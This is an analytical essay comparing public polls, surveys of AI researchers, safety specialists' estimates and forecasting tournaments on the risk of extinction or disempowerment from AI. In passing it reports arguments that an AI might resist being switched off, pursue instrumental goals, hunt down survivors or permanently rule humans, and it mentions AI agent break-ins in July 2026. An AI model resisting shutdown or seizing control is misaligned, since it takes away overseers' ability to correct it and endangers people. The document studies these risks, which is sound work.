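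So the 2025 result is consistent with the 2026 polls in which liberals and Democrats were more worried about AI. Opinion may have shifted in the year between them. Even if it didn't, someone worried about both climate change and AI may leave AI off a short list.

### Harms short of extinction

Other surveys ask about a wider range of harm. In 2019, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) published a survey of 2,000 Americans that compared 15 global risks. GovAI's *Topline questionnaire* defined a global risk as something that could significantly harm at least 10% of the world's population. This definition is much broader than that of a global catastrophe because it doesn't require any deaths.

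In GovAI's *Additional data analysis results*, people gave harmful consequences of AI an average likelihood of 45%, tied with synthetic biology for the lowest of the 15 risks. Natural disasters got 69% and cyberattacks 68%. AI's average impact score was 2.29, while weapons of mass destruction scored highest at 3.04. Multiplying average likelihood by average impact gives a crude measure of expected harm, on which AI ranks last at 1.03, compared with 1.98 for natural disasters.

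Only "failure to address climate change" scored lower than AI for impact, at 2.25. Yet extreme weather, one of the main ways climate change hurts people, scored 2.73. Respondents probably found a storm easier to picture than a failure of policy. The phrase "harmful consequences of AI" is just as abstract, and most people in 2019 may have associated it more with a faulty hiring program than with a machine that escapes control.

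By the spring of 2026, AI had climbed much higher in at least one ranking, Chapman University's annual survey of Americans' fears. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports that AI made the top ten for the first time and ranked above climate change. According to KPQ's *America's Top Fears Just Changed* (2026), 51.9% feared that AI would harm the political process, which ranked third behind corrupt government officials (61.1%) and American involvement in another world war (58%). Fear of AI hurting the economy ranked seventh, at 49.7%.

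Neither of these fears concerns extinction. They are closer to the worry about false information online, which seven in ten Americans called a major threat to the country in a March 2025 Pew Research Center survey. The exact rankings also mean little, since only 2.2 points separate third from seventh. Chapman also asked about AI in at least five ways, including its effects on the environment, jobs and personal relationships, so AI had more chances to rank high than a danger the survey asked about only once.

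Marketplace reports that in the Chapman survey, people who use AI a lot worry about it less. This seems to conflict with earlier polling. In 2023, YouGov found that 63% of frequent users were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used it. Frequent users in early 2023 were a small and probably young group, and young people in that poll were more afraid of extinction from AI. Someone can also find AI useful at work, worry less about its effect on the economy, and still think it might one day escape control.

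### How events reorder the list

News can raise concern about a danger within weeks. In January 2022, 43% of Britons picked nuclear war as one of the most likely causes of human extinction, and 42% picked climate change. When YouGov asked again after Russia invaded Ukraine, 61% picked nuclear war and 41% picked climate change.

The coronavirus pandemic had a much smaller effect on what people thought could end humanity. YouGov (2022) found that 30% of Britons picked a pandemic, compared with 27% in 2016, a difference within the margin of error. But support for a government contingency plan against a pandemic rose by 11 points to 84%.

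The break-ins by AI agents in July 2026 could plausibly have raised demand for safeguards more than belief in extinction, as the pandemic did. People can want a plan for a danger without ranking it highly. Most Britons wanted plans for at least six possible causes of extinction, and Kerr, Boyd and Wilson (2025), in *Majority public support for government action on catastrophic risks*, report majority support among New Zealanders for planning on risks such as nuclear conflict, engineered pandemics and AI. Such plans are easy to favour because respondents do not have to give up anything for them.

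### Likely, but not a priority

Voters must choose between issues when they can name only two. In The Argument's June 2026 poll, 27% of voters thought extinction from AI was likely and 6% put AI among their top two issues, but only about 2% did both.

That is roughly 7% of the voters who thought extinction likely. Among everyone else, about 4 in 73, or 5% to 6%, put AI in their top two. Because the published figures are rounded, the two rates could well be equal. Voters who thought extinction likely were therefore barely more inclined, if at all, to treat AI as a leading issue. About two-thirds of the voters who put AI in their top two had some other reason, perhaps their jobs or their children's schooling.

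Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs argue that the danger stays theoretical until people notice it in their own lives. They point out that voters opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, where AI is already most widespread. Jain compares this to abortion. Polls showed that Americans disliked the idea of ending *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights, but did not show how badly ending it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court had overturned it. Yank-Jacobs fears that it may take a crisis to make AI a priority.

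Evidence from 2023 fits their account. When Rethink Priorities asked Americans how much they worried about the negative effects of AI in their daily lives, 72% said only a little or not at all. A general expectation that AI would do more harm than good distinguished those who did worry more than a belief in extinction from AI did. The researchers suggest that losing a job is easier to imagine than the end of humanity, and that people may worry more about things they feel able to prepare for.

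*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) uses this pattern to argue that campaigners should mobilise the public around everyday concerns such as employment, relationships and mental health, so that AI becomes a more pressing political issue and voters demand regulation. This may well work, because most voters who already prioritise AI do not seem to be motivated by the risk of extinction. However, a campaign about chatbots and jobs might win rules on those issues that do little to prevent humans losing control of AI.

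The Argument finished its poll a month before the July break-ins, so its 6% is most useful as a baseline. A much higher figure on the same question around the November 2026 elections would support the view that people need to see a danger before they vote on it. In June, Jain thought it was too early to predict the political effects and said that anyone who claimed to know them was lying.

### Company heads and the public

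The heads of AI companies who signed the 2023 statement on extinction put AI in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war. The public agreed with the statement by 59% to 26%, according to Rethink Priorities. This result is compatible with the survey in which 4% called AI the most likely cause of extinction, because someone can agree that the world should treat AI as a priority alongside other dangers while believing that nuclear war is far more likely. People also tend to agree with reasonable-sounding statements when pollsters read them aloud.

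When Rethink Priorities looked at why people had rejected the statement, the most common theme, in 36% of their answers, was that other priorities mattered more. Climate change, which the statement had not mentioned, came up particularly often. If the 36% holds for everyone who disagreed, about 9% of the public rejected the statement at least partly because they would put something else first, which is different from thinking the danger isn't real.

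According to *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (2026), a gap of this kind may reflect public ignorance, but it may also reveal public concerns that experts should engage with more. This particular gap calls for further caution because the signatories volunteered and several of them run AI companies. Their statement shows that some very well-informed people rank AI with nuclear war, but not how business or political leaders in general would rank it.

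### What a low rank can hide

People can rank AI low and still think it very dangerous. In an American survey that Rethink Priorities conducted before its British one, the median estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was about 15%, a high probability for such an outcome, although the most common single answer was about 1%. Someone who gives AI 15% would rank it below nuclear war if they gave nuclear war 20%, but above it if they gave nuclear war 5%, even though their fear of AI is the same in both cases.

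AI's rank also depends on which other dangers a survey includes. RAND's *U.S. Adults’ Perceptions of Six Possible Global Threats and Hazards* covers AI, asteroids and comets, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes, but not world war. If YouGov had left world war out of its 2023 ratings of concern, AI would have come fourth instead of fifth, with the same 46%.

The dangers also overlap. A government might let an AI system control its nuclear weapons, or a terrorist might use one to design a virus. A respondent who fears either outcome has to decide whether to count it as a danger from AI, and two people with the same fear may answer differently. Lists of extinction risks also leave out inequality, presumably because few people expect it to kill everyone, so they can't be used to compare fear of AI with concern about inequality.

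## Surveys of AI researchers

Researchers who publish on AI typically give a lower probability of catastrophe than the public does. The median American in Rethink Priorities' survey said about 15%. In the longest-running survey of AI researchers, the median has been 5% or 10%, even though the questions covered more than extinction and mostly set no deadline. But researchers disagree widely. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the middle 90% of answers to one question in 2023 ranged from 0% to 70%.

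### Four rounds of one survey

Katja Grace leads AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed authors at leading AI venues four times since 2016. In the first survey, 352 researchers gave probabilities for five possible long-run effects on humanity of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports median probabilities of 20% for an extremely good outcome, 25% for a good one, 20% for a neutral one, 10% for a bad one and 5% for an extremely bad one, such as human extinction. These add up to only 80% because the medians of separate answers need not sum to 100%.

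The median of 5% means that at least half of the respondents gave the extremely bad outcome a probability of 5% or more. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* wrongly describes it as 5% of the experts predicting a catastrophe, which would make the worried researchers a tiny minority.

AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reports that the 2022 median was again 5%. For the 2023 round, which Grace and colleagues described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the team widened its invitations from two publication venues to six. It ran the fourth round in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site, reports that the team wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 responses and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according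 to 1,580 researchers* calls the fourth round the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, though the project's own 2023 round was much larger.

| Round | Researchers | Median probability | Year by which HLMI is as likely as not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 5%, extremely bad outcome | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 5%, extremely bad outcome | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 5%, extinction or disempowerment | 2047 |
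| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10%, extinction or disempowerment | 2042 |

Between 2022 and 2023, the date by which researchers expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 12 years closer, but the median probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%. As a group, they apparently did not come to think HLMI more dangerous.

In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 68% of respondents thought high-level machine intelligence was more likely to turn out well than badly. Nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

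### What the wording does to the answer

The questions that mention disempowerment come in three versions, which AI Impacts assigns at random. The general version asks how likely it is that future advances in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The control version names "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" as the cause. The 100-year version adds a deadline of a century to the general wording.

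According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, two versions of the 2023 survey's question about AI ruining humanity had a median answer of 5%, and one had a median of 10%. The higher figure came from the version about losing control of AI. That is only one of the ways in which advances in AI could ruin humanity, so the answer to the general version should be at least as high. YouGov found the same pattern among the public, with more people worried about extinction from nuclear weapons than about extinction in general. Specialists, too, probably find a disaster more believable when the question includes a cause.

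The deadline had no effect on the median. Perhaps most researchers think a catastrophe would come this century if it came at all, or perhaps they paid little attention to the time limit. The share of researchers who gave a probability of at least 10% varied more, from 38% to 51% depending on the question.

Wording matters far more when researchers predict dates. In the 2024 round, the median year was 2042 for HLMI, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 for the automation of every occupation. Such machines could presumably do every job, and the survey team cannot fully explain the 56-year gap.

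By comparison, the risk estimates look fairly stable. AI Impacts argues that the median researcher put the risk at 5% or more under every wording it used, and the 2023 data support this. However, Zhang and colleagues found a median of 2% with a question that AI Impacts describes as similar but not identical.

### Whether the estimate doubled

On the general question, the median rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in December 2024, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Respondents tend to choose round numbers, so the median can double when fairly few people change their answers.

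The change in the mean could be due to chance. About half of the respondents received the general question in 2023. If the same was true in 2024 and answers varied about as much, the means of two samples from an unchanged population would differ by two points or more about one time in twenty.

SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* gives a median of 10% for the 1,489 answers to all three versions combined. Of these answers, 51% were at 10% or higher and 26% were at 25% or higher. The combined median would have dropped below 10% if two or three in every hundred respondents, all from the more worried half, had not answered. It is safer to say that about half of the researchers who answered gave at least 10%, and that worry in the profession has probably risen a little.

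### The nine in ten who did not reply

About 10% of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2024 responded, down from 15% in 2023. Grace points to an analysis that found response rates of around 10% were normal for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations. But a sample with a normal response rate can be biased if people worried about AI are more likely to take part.

She replies more convincingly that the 2023 invitation did not tell people the survey would ask about risk. It described the topic as "the future of AI progress," and human extinction first came up on the third page of questions. Only about 15% of people who looked at the questions left without answering any, and about 95% of those who answered one reached the end. The team also paid respondents, to give people with no special interest in the subject a reason to spend 15 minutes on the survey.

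AI safety researchers were probably more likely than others to respond, as AI Impacts accepts. But only 10.3% of respondents in 2023 said they had been particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Even if all of them were safety researchers with above-average estimates, removing them would shift the median to roughly the 45th percentile of the original answers, which was still 5%.

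That strongly supports the 5% figure for 2023, but it would not support the 10% figure for 2024, because removing even a third as many worried respondents would lower the combined median below 10%.

Some response bias also lowered the survey's estimates of the risk of extinction or disempowerment. People who had studied as undergraduates in Asia were less likely than average to respond, and those who did gave higher estimates of this risk. Women responded at about two-thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but they made up only about a tenth of the researchers contacted, which limits the effect of their lower response rate on the results.

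The missing company researchers are harder to account for. Portfolio reports that the survey team thinks the sample probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts finds researchers to survey. Researchers from industry as a whole gave a median of at least 5% in 2023, but most of industry does not build the most advanced models. It is also unclear how the omission affects the result, because someone who thinks the work is very dangerous might refuse a job at such a company or take one to make the work safer.

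The 2024 answers were also more than 18 months old when they were published, and respondents gave them well before the break-ins of July 2026.

### Does asking for a number create one?

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* raises a different objection, that questions about extinction promote the idea they are meant to measure. It also reports critics' complaint that speculative disasters distract people from discrimination, privacy and labour rights. AI Impacts replies that half of its 2023 respondents considered everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before the survey mentioned extinction.

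People who answer 5% may mean something far smaller. In a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues, some respondents saw examples of rare events, such as death by lightning at 1 in 300,000, before answering in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of the probability of extinction were nearly a million times lower than estimates in the usual format. Grace doubts that her own respondents were just rounding up. Someone who believed 0.0001% and wanted a whole number would write 0 or 1, and would have little reason to write 5.

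Her reply deals well with rounding, but less well with people who have no view and write down a small, respectable-looking number. Respondents who had thought about the subject only "a little" or "very little" gave a median of 5%, the same as the whole sample. AI Impacts takes this to mean that enthusiasts did not produce the result, but a critic could argue that 5% is what people write when they have hardly considered the matter.

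Researchers who had thought about the issue a lot gave similar, somewhat higher figures, so inattention probably does not fully explain them. But Grace sees little reason to treat the estimates as highly reliable, and adds that when answers differ this widely, they must be fairly inaccurate on average. She thinks they are still useful as evidence against the old claim that nobody who works in AI is worried, and the survey does make that claim hard to defend.

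She also concedes that the answers may have little to do with literal extinction. Some respondents wrote in other disasters, and "disempowerment" may make people think of quite different causes. A headline that gives 10% as researchers' estimate of extinction risk is therefore wrong, or at least unsupported.

### What researchers worry about more

In the 2024 round, 83% of respondents thought the spread of false information through AI deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years. The share was 77% for large-scale manipulation of public opinion, around 70% for growing inequality, and 46% for a powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

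Existential risk ranks even lower when researchers have to bring it up themselves. In a 2025 survey, O'Donovan and colleagues asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question, and Portfolio reports that 3% named existential risk as their main concern. AI Impacts considers this survey weaker than its own, partly because only 4% of those invited took part. The two results are still compatible, because a researcher can give catastrophe a 10% chance and spend far more time worrying about deepfakes. Similarly, voters in The Argument's poll called extinction likely but left AI out of their top two issues.

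Support for safety research has grown. In 2016, 47% of researchers wanted the field to give AI safety a higher priority, and *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) found 68% in a later survey. In the 2024 round, 72% wanted more safety research. But the 2021 paper defined safety broadly enough to include making systems more robust and trustworthy, so a researcher could support it for reasons unrelated to extinction, such as making a braking system more reliable.

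AI researchers were evenly split on the pace of AI development at the end of 2024. AI Impacts asked which speed over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic, and 34% chose a faster one, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. The share choosing "much slower" had grown from 5% to 9%.

### A small survey after the break-ins

Researchers gave more cautious answers, though to a different question, when the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 people who had published or contributed to papers on AI between 1 and 9 October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 39.2% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems and 15.7% wanted a temporary halt, so 54.9% favoured one or the other. Another 25.5% wanted to keep the current pace. Sandle (2026) very probably covered the same survey in *AI researchers sound alarm over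 self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, which reported in November that more than half of researchers favoured slowing or stopping.

Even a random sample of 103 would have a margin of error of nearly ten points, so the true share could be under half. The difference between 34% and 55% also can't be read as a trend, because the samples came from different lists and the surveys asked different questions. AI Impacts asked what speed would make people most optimistic, while Cybernews asked what should happen to the most advanced systems.

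Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that more than four in ten of the Cybernews respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe this century. That share is no higher than the 51% in the 2024 round, so these estimates do not suggest a surge of fear either.

Of the researchers, 37.9% chose human misuse as the greatest danger of the next ten years, 28.2% chose structural effects such as the concentration of power, and 20.4% chose AI systems that pursue unintended goals. The American public also ranked misuse above uncontrolled machines in the Quinnipiac poll. But 63.7% of the researchers found it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, so many of those who chose misuse evidently also take the danger of uncontrolled AI seriously.

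### Safety leaders and other specialists

People who work on AI safety give much higher figures. In February 2026, leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and related fields who were due to attend the Summit on Existential Security estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers publicly, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. Comparing that median with the 10% that ordinary researchers gave for AI Impacts' general question understates the gap, because AI Impacts' question had no deadline.

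Müller and Bostrom found a similar gap in a survey they ran between 2012 and 2014. According to Astral Codex Ten, technical AI researchers put the probability of an existential catastrophe at around 7%, while people in the philosophy of AI and other speculative fields put it at around 20%. Forecasters with strong track records have tended to give lower estimates than either group.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers a broader group of 272 experts from 37 countries who work in universities, companies, governments and civil society. It is a Delphi study, in which experts answer in rounds and can revise their views after seeing the group's. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant role or three substantial research contributions, so this group, too, consists largely of people who chose to work on AI's risks or governance.

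Its scale suits uncertain respondents better than a single worry rating. Each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, and could therefore record that a risk would probably do little damage but had a small chance of ending in disaster. However, the catastrophic level included events far short of extinction, since it covered any financial loss of at least $100 billion, such as that from Hurricane Katrina. A probability of "catastrophe" from this study therefore can't be compared with the 10% from AI Impacts or the 25% from the summit.

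### Why 241 language models add no votes

In November 2026, Kauk put AI Impacts' general question to 241 language models from 33 developers. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of the models' answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the human researchers gave.

This agreement is weaker evidence than 241 independent opinions would be, because language models learn from heavily overlapping collections of text, which may well include this question and published answers to it. Developers then train the models further in how to respond. In 18% of their explanations, the models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources.

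However, the exact match with the researchers' latest median is probably a coincidence. Half of the models came out before March 2026, about six months before AI Impacts published its 10%, and newer models did not give higher estimates than older ones. Their estimates may instead reflect a rough average of everything people had written on the subject, as Kauk suggests.

More expensive models produced higher risk estimates, rising from about 7% for the cheapest to about 13% for the most expensive. If price tracks ability, the higher estimates might reflect a better understanding of what AI can do, or just a more faithful reproduction of published estimates. Kauk's data are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

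### Why the experts disagree

Severin Field tried to explain the disagreement in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) by surveying 111 AI experts about the main ideas and arguments in AI safety. They fell roughly into two camps, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and one that saw it as an agent they may not be able to control. This difference could account for much of the spread in the estimates. If a dangerous system is a tool, its operators can switch it off and repair it, and extinction requires a long series of human blunders, whereas an agent might resist their attempts to stop or fix it.

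Field also found that only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, the prediction that AI systems with very different goals will pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as avoiding being switched off. The experts who were least concerned about catastrophe were also the least familiar with such ideas. Even so, 78% of all the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

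Experts also disagree about how fast AI will improve. In the 2016 round of AI Impacts' survey, 29% thought the argument for an intelligence explosion, in which machines that do research set off extremely rapid progress, was probably correct, and 50% thought it probably wasn't. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that experts were asked in 2025 whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of them put the chance at 81% and another quarter at 30%.

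### Who goes into AI safety

People who already expect disaster from AI have the most reason to study the arguments about its risks and to work on them professionally, so Field's result does not show that sceptics would worry more if they knew those arguments.

Suppose there are 1,000 doctoral students in AI, of whom 900 put the existential risk from AI at 5% and 100 put it at 40%. If 1% of the less worried students and 20% of the more worried ones go into AI safety, the field gains 9 people who say 5% and 20 who say 40%. These newcomers will soon know the field's terminology, and their median estimate is 40% even though nobody has changed their mind.

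AI Impacts' data allow a rough test of whether learning about the danger makes people worry. In 2023, researchers who had thought a great deal about smarter-than-human machines gave only somewhat higher estimates than those who had hardly thought about them. If learning about the danger reliably made people worry, the difference should have been far larger. This suggests that reflection alone would not bring most researchers close to the safety leaders' 25%, and that self-selection could explain much of the gap. The test is imperfect because someone may have thought for years about what such machines would do to jobs without meeting the arguments that Field asked about.

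The Harvard audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* gave far higher estimates than AI researchers, even before the event began. Self-selection probably also explains much of this gap.

Other AI researchers are self-selected too. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases and make people rich is more likely to spend a career building it than someone who expects it to kill people, so the 5% and 10% medians may be too low for much the same reason that the safety leaders' 25% may be too high. Neither group is neutral, but people's reasons for entering a field don't determine whether they are right about it. Someone who becomes a flood engineer out of fear of floods may still judge the risk of flooding correctly.

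To separate learning from self-selection, researchers would have to ask students for their estimates before they choose a specialism and again several years into their careers. Comparing safety specialists with everyone else at one point in time can't separate the two, however large the sample.

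## Forecasting tournaments and panels

A researcher who answers 5% in a survey may have thought about the question for only a minute, and will probably never have to defend the number. Organisers of forecasting tournaments, by contrast, define each event clearly enough that someone could later check whether it happened, pay participants for accuracy, ask them for written reasons, and let them read and criticise one another's arguments.

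The Forecasting Research Institute ran the largest such exercise on threats to humanity, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. It recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in AI, nuclear weapons, biology and related fields, who forecast alone and later debated their forecasts in teams. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that the median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. For a catastrophe caused by AI, the medians were 2.13% and 12%.

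In the tournament, "extinction" meant fewer than 5,000 people left alive, and "catastrophe" meant that more than 10% of humanity died within five years. Neither definition covers a future in which machines permanently rule over eight billion living people. The AI Impacts surveys, with medians of 5% or 10%, did cover that outcome, so their figures and the tournament's 3% measure different things.

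Participants last updated their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the forecasts reflect what well-informed people believed at that time.

### Scoring a forecast about 2100

The institute could not wait until 2100 to reward forecasters, so for dates after 2030 it used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say. They scored higher the closer these predictions about the groups came to the groups' actual answers.

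Forecasters can be scored on how well they predict other people's answers. If Ana predicts that superforecasters will put extinction from AI at 1% and experts at 4%, while Ben predicts 10% and 15%, Ana scores better because the groups answered 0.38% and 3%. The hope is that careful people who have weighed the evidence will end up near the truth, so that predicting their answers takes much the same work as predicting the event. Hadshar cites evidence that people who predict others' answers well also make better short-range forecasts, but it is unclear whether that holds over decades. The method also can't detect a mistake that everyone shares.

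In the tournament, people with high reciprocal scores gave lower probabilities of extinction. The five AI experts in the top fifth of scorers gave a median probability of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, less than a tenth of the median for all AI experts. The 16 superforecasters in the top fifth gave a median of 0.088%.

The top scorers gave lower estimates of risk, but their figures deserve little extra weight. Superforecasters outscored experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' forecasts, and superforecasters are a small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts with each other. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts' forecasts. People also tend to assume that others think as they do, so someone with a low estimate could score well just by being surrounded by people with low estimates.

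### AI, nuclear war and pathogens

The tournament is especially useful for comparing dangers because it defined catastrophe and extinction the same way for each one. The nuclear figures below come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*, and the pathogen figures come from Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* The experts in each row are specialists in that danger, except in the last row, which covers experts from every field.

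| Cause, by 2100 | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Catastrophe, experts | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.85% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| Any cause | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% |

About 30 AI experts and 13 nuclear experts gave these forecasts, and only seven biorisk experts completed the final survey on pathogens. The institute kept the most dangerous pathogen questions out of the team discussions because it feared participants might write down dangerous ideas.

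Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. Several pointed out that a nuclear war would mostly hit the Northern Hemisphere and that people on remote islands would probably survive it. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* suggests that AI ranked first for extinction because it could hunt down survivors. Some participants doubted that an AI would do this, since it would have little reason to make the great effort needed to kill people in very remote places.

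Opinion polls give the opposite order, with nuclear war as the leading cause of extinction and AI far behind. Most respondents have probably never considered whether a few thousand survivors would mean humanity had escaped extinction. The institute also surveyed 478 college graduates, whose median estimate for extinction from nuclear weapons was 2%, well above the medians of both superforecasters and nuclear experts.

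Part of that gap may come from the percentage format, which greatly raised the public's estimates in the experiment by Karger and colleagues. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, an employee of the institute guessed that the format had affected tournament participants less, because most experts had already thought their views through and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but it would be good to test it, especially on forecasts as small as 0.0018%.

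Despite the low probability estimates, both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share when the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers among the risks. The institute also asked how they would divide $50 billion if nobody were yet spending anything on these risks. By the end of the tournament, superforecasters gave the most to nuclear risk and the second most to AI. Hadshar suggests they may have thought AI was underfunded at the time without thinking it the greater danger.

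### Four months of argument

Participants could earn money for persuading others, and they had four months in which to do it. Few people changed their minds.

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) say this would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence impartially. They think it more likely that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when the outcome would come too late to embarrass them. This explanation fits the finding that the people most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. These people also overestimated how worried others were.

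Some participants had more ordinary explanations. One recalled waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time they had forgotten the subject, and said that a dozen mostly anonymous usernames never felt like a team. According to another commenter, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. A livelier format might have changed more minds, though people often keep their opinions even after lively arguments.

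Self-selection may also explain part of why the experts were more worried than the superforecasters, as it may for the AI safety leaders' worry. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that has long treated AI as one of the gravest dangers, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

### What lies under the numbers

Superforecasters remained more sceptical than AI experts even when the institute asked both groups to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist by 2070. It asked this after the tournament to test whether the sceptics simply thought powerful AI was far off. It defined AGI as cheap AI systems that can fully replace human labour, or that change the world about as profoundly. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to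 6%.

The experts' estimate was therefore about nine times the superforecasters', and still six times as high when both groups assumed that the technology would arrive. The two questions defined extinction slightly differently, but most of the disagreement remained under that assumption.

The remaining disagreement was largely about what an advanced AI would do and how people would respond. The worried participants argued that a system might act against people first to avoid being switched off, or might use up resources that they need to survive. They also thought governments and companies would hand critical systems to AI because it was so much more efficient. Sceptics replied that people would see the danger and refuse, that regulation would work, and that killing everyone is logistically very hard. The two sides also disagreed about whether AI has to succeed only once, which makes every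 small failure of control more serious, or has to overcome many separate human defences.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes an attempt to explain this disagreement by bringing together 22 people with strongly opposed views. The concerned group, all experts in relevant fields, put the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%. The sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that could be answered by 2030 and whose answers would do the most to change their minds. They expected the answer to one of the best questions to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only about one point.

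The two groups agreed much more about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that AI would severely harm humanity by causing extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. This outcome was broader than the one for 2100, which explains some of the agreement. Even so, a sceptic who gives 0.12% for this century and 30% for the next thousand years thinks AI could severely harm humanity, but seems to expect slower change, with more time for people to notice and correct problems.

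### What had come true by 2025

The tournament also included short-range questions, partly to see whether people who got them right were more worried or less worried about the distant future. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 of the 172 questions that had an answer by mid-2025.

Superforecasters and AI experts both badly underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and AI experts 8.6%. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the actual outcomes on the Olympiad and three other tests, which covered mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The experts' average was 24.6%.

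The experts' better record on AI does not clearly support their higher estimates of risk, because the two groups were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions. Both were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, whereas the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. The experts expected faster technical progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen. Their better record on AI may therefore partly reflect general optimism about technology, as well as knowledge of the subject.

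Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of many forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but still did not beat the trend rule.

Participants' short-range accuracy was almost unrelated to their beliefs about long-term risk. The most accurate quarter was not consistently either more or less worried than the least accurate quarter. The tournament's results so far therefore don't favor either the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% or the experts' 3%. But they do give a reason to distrust any low estimate that depended on AI progressing slowly.

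### The expert panel in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's newer project, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), surveys computer scientists, economists, technologists, superforecasters and members of the public every month. Wave 9 of the survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, covered the risk of catastrophe. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the results.

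The institute asked for forecasts under two assumptions about AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert put the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100, defined as in the tournament, at 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress. The figures were 1% and 5% for 2050, and 0.08% and 1% for 2030. The institute describes the increase as roughly fivefold, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold.

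Even assuming rapid progress, the panel's 10% is slightly below the 12% that AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave without that assumption. The tournament recruited partly among people who study existential risk, while the panel draws on a much wider group, so the difference does not show that experts have become less concerned.

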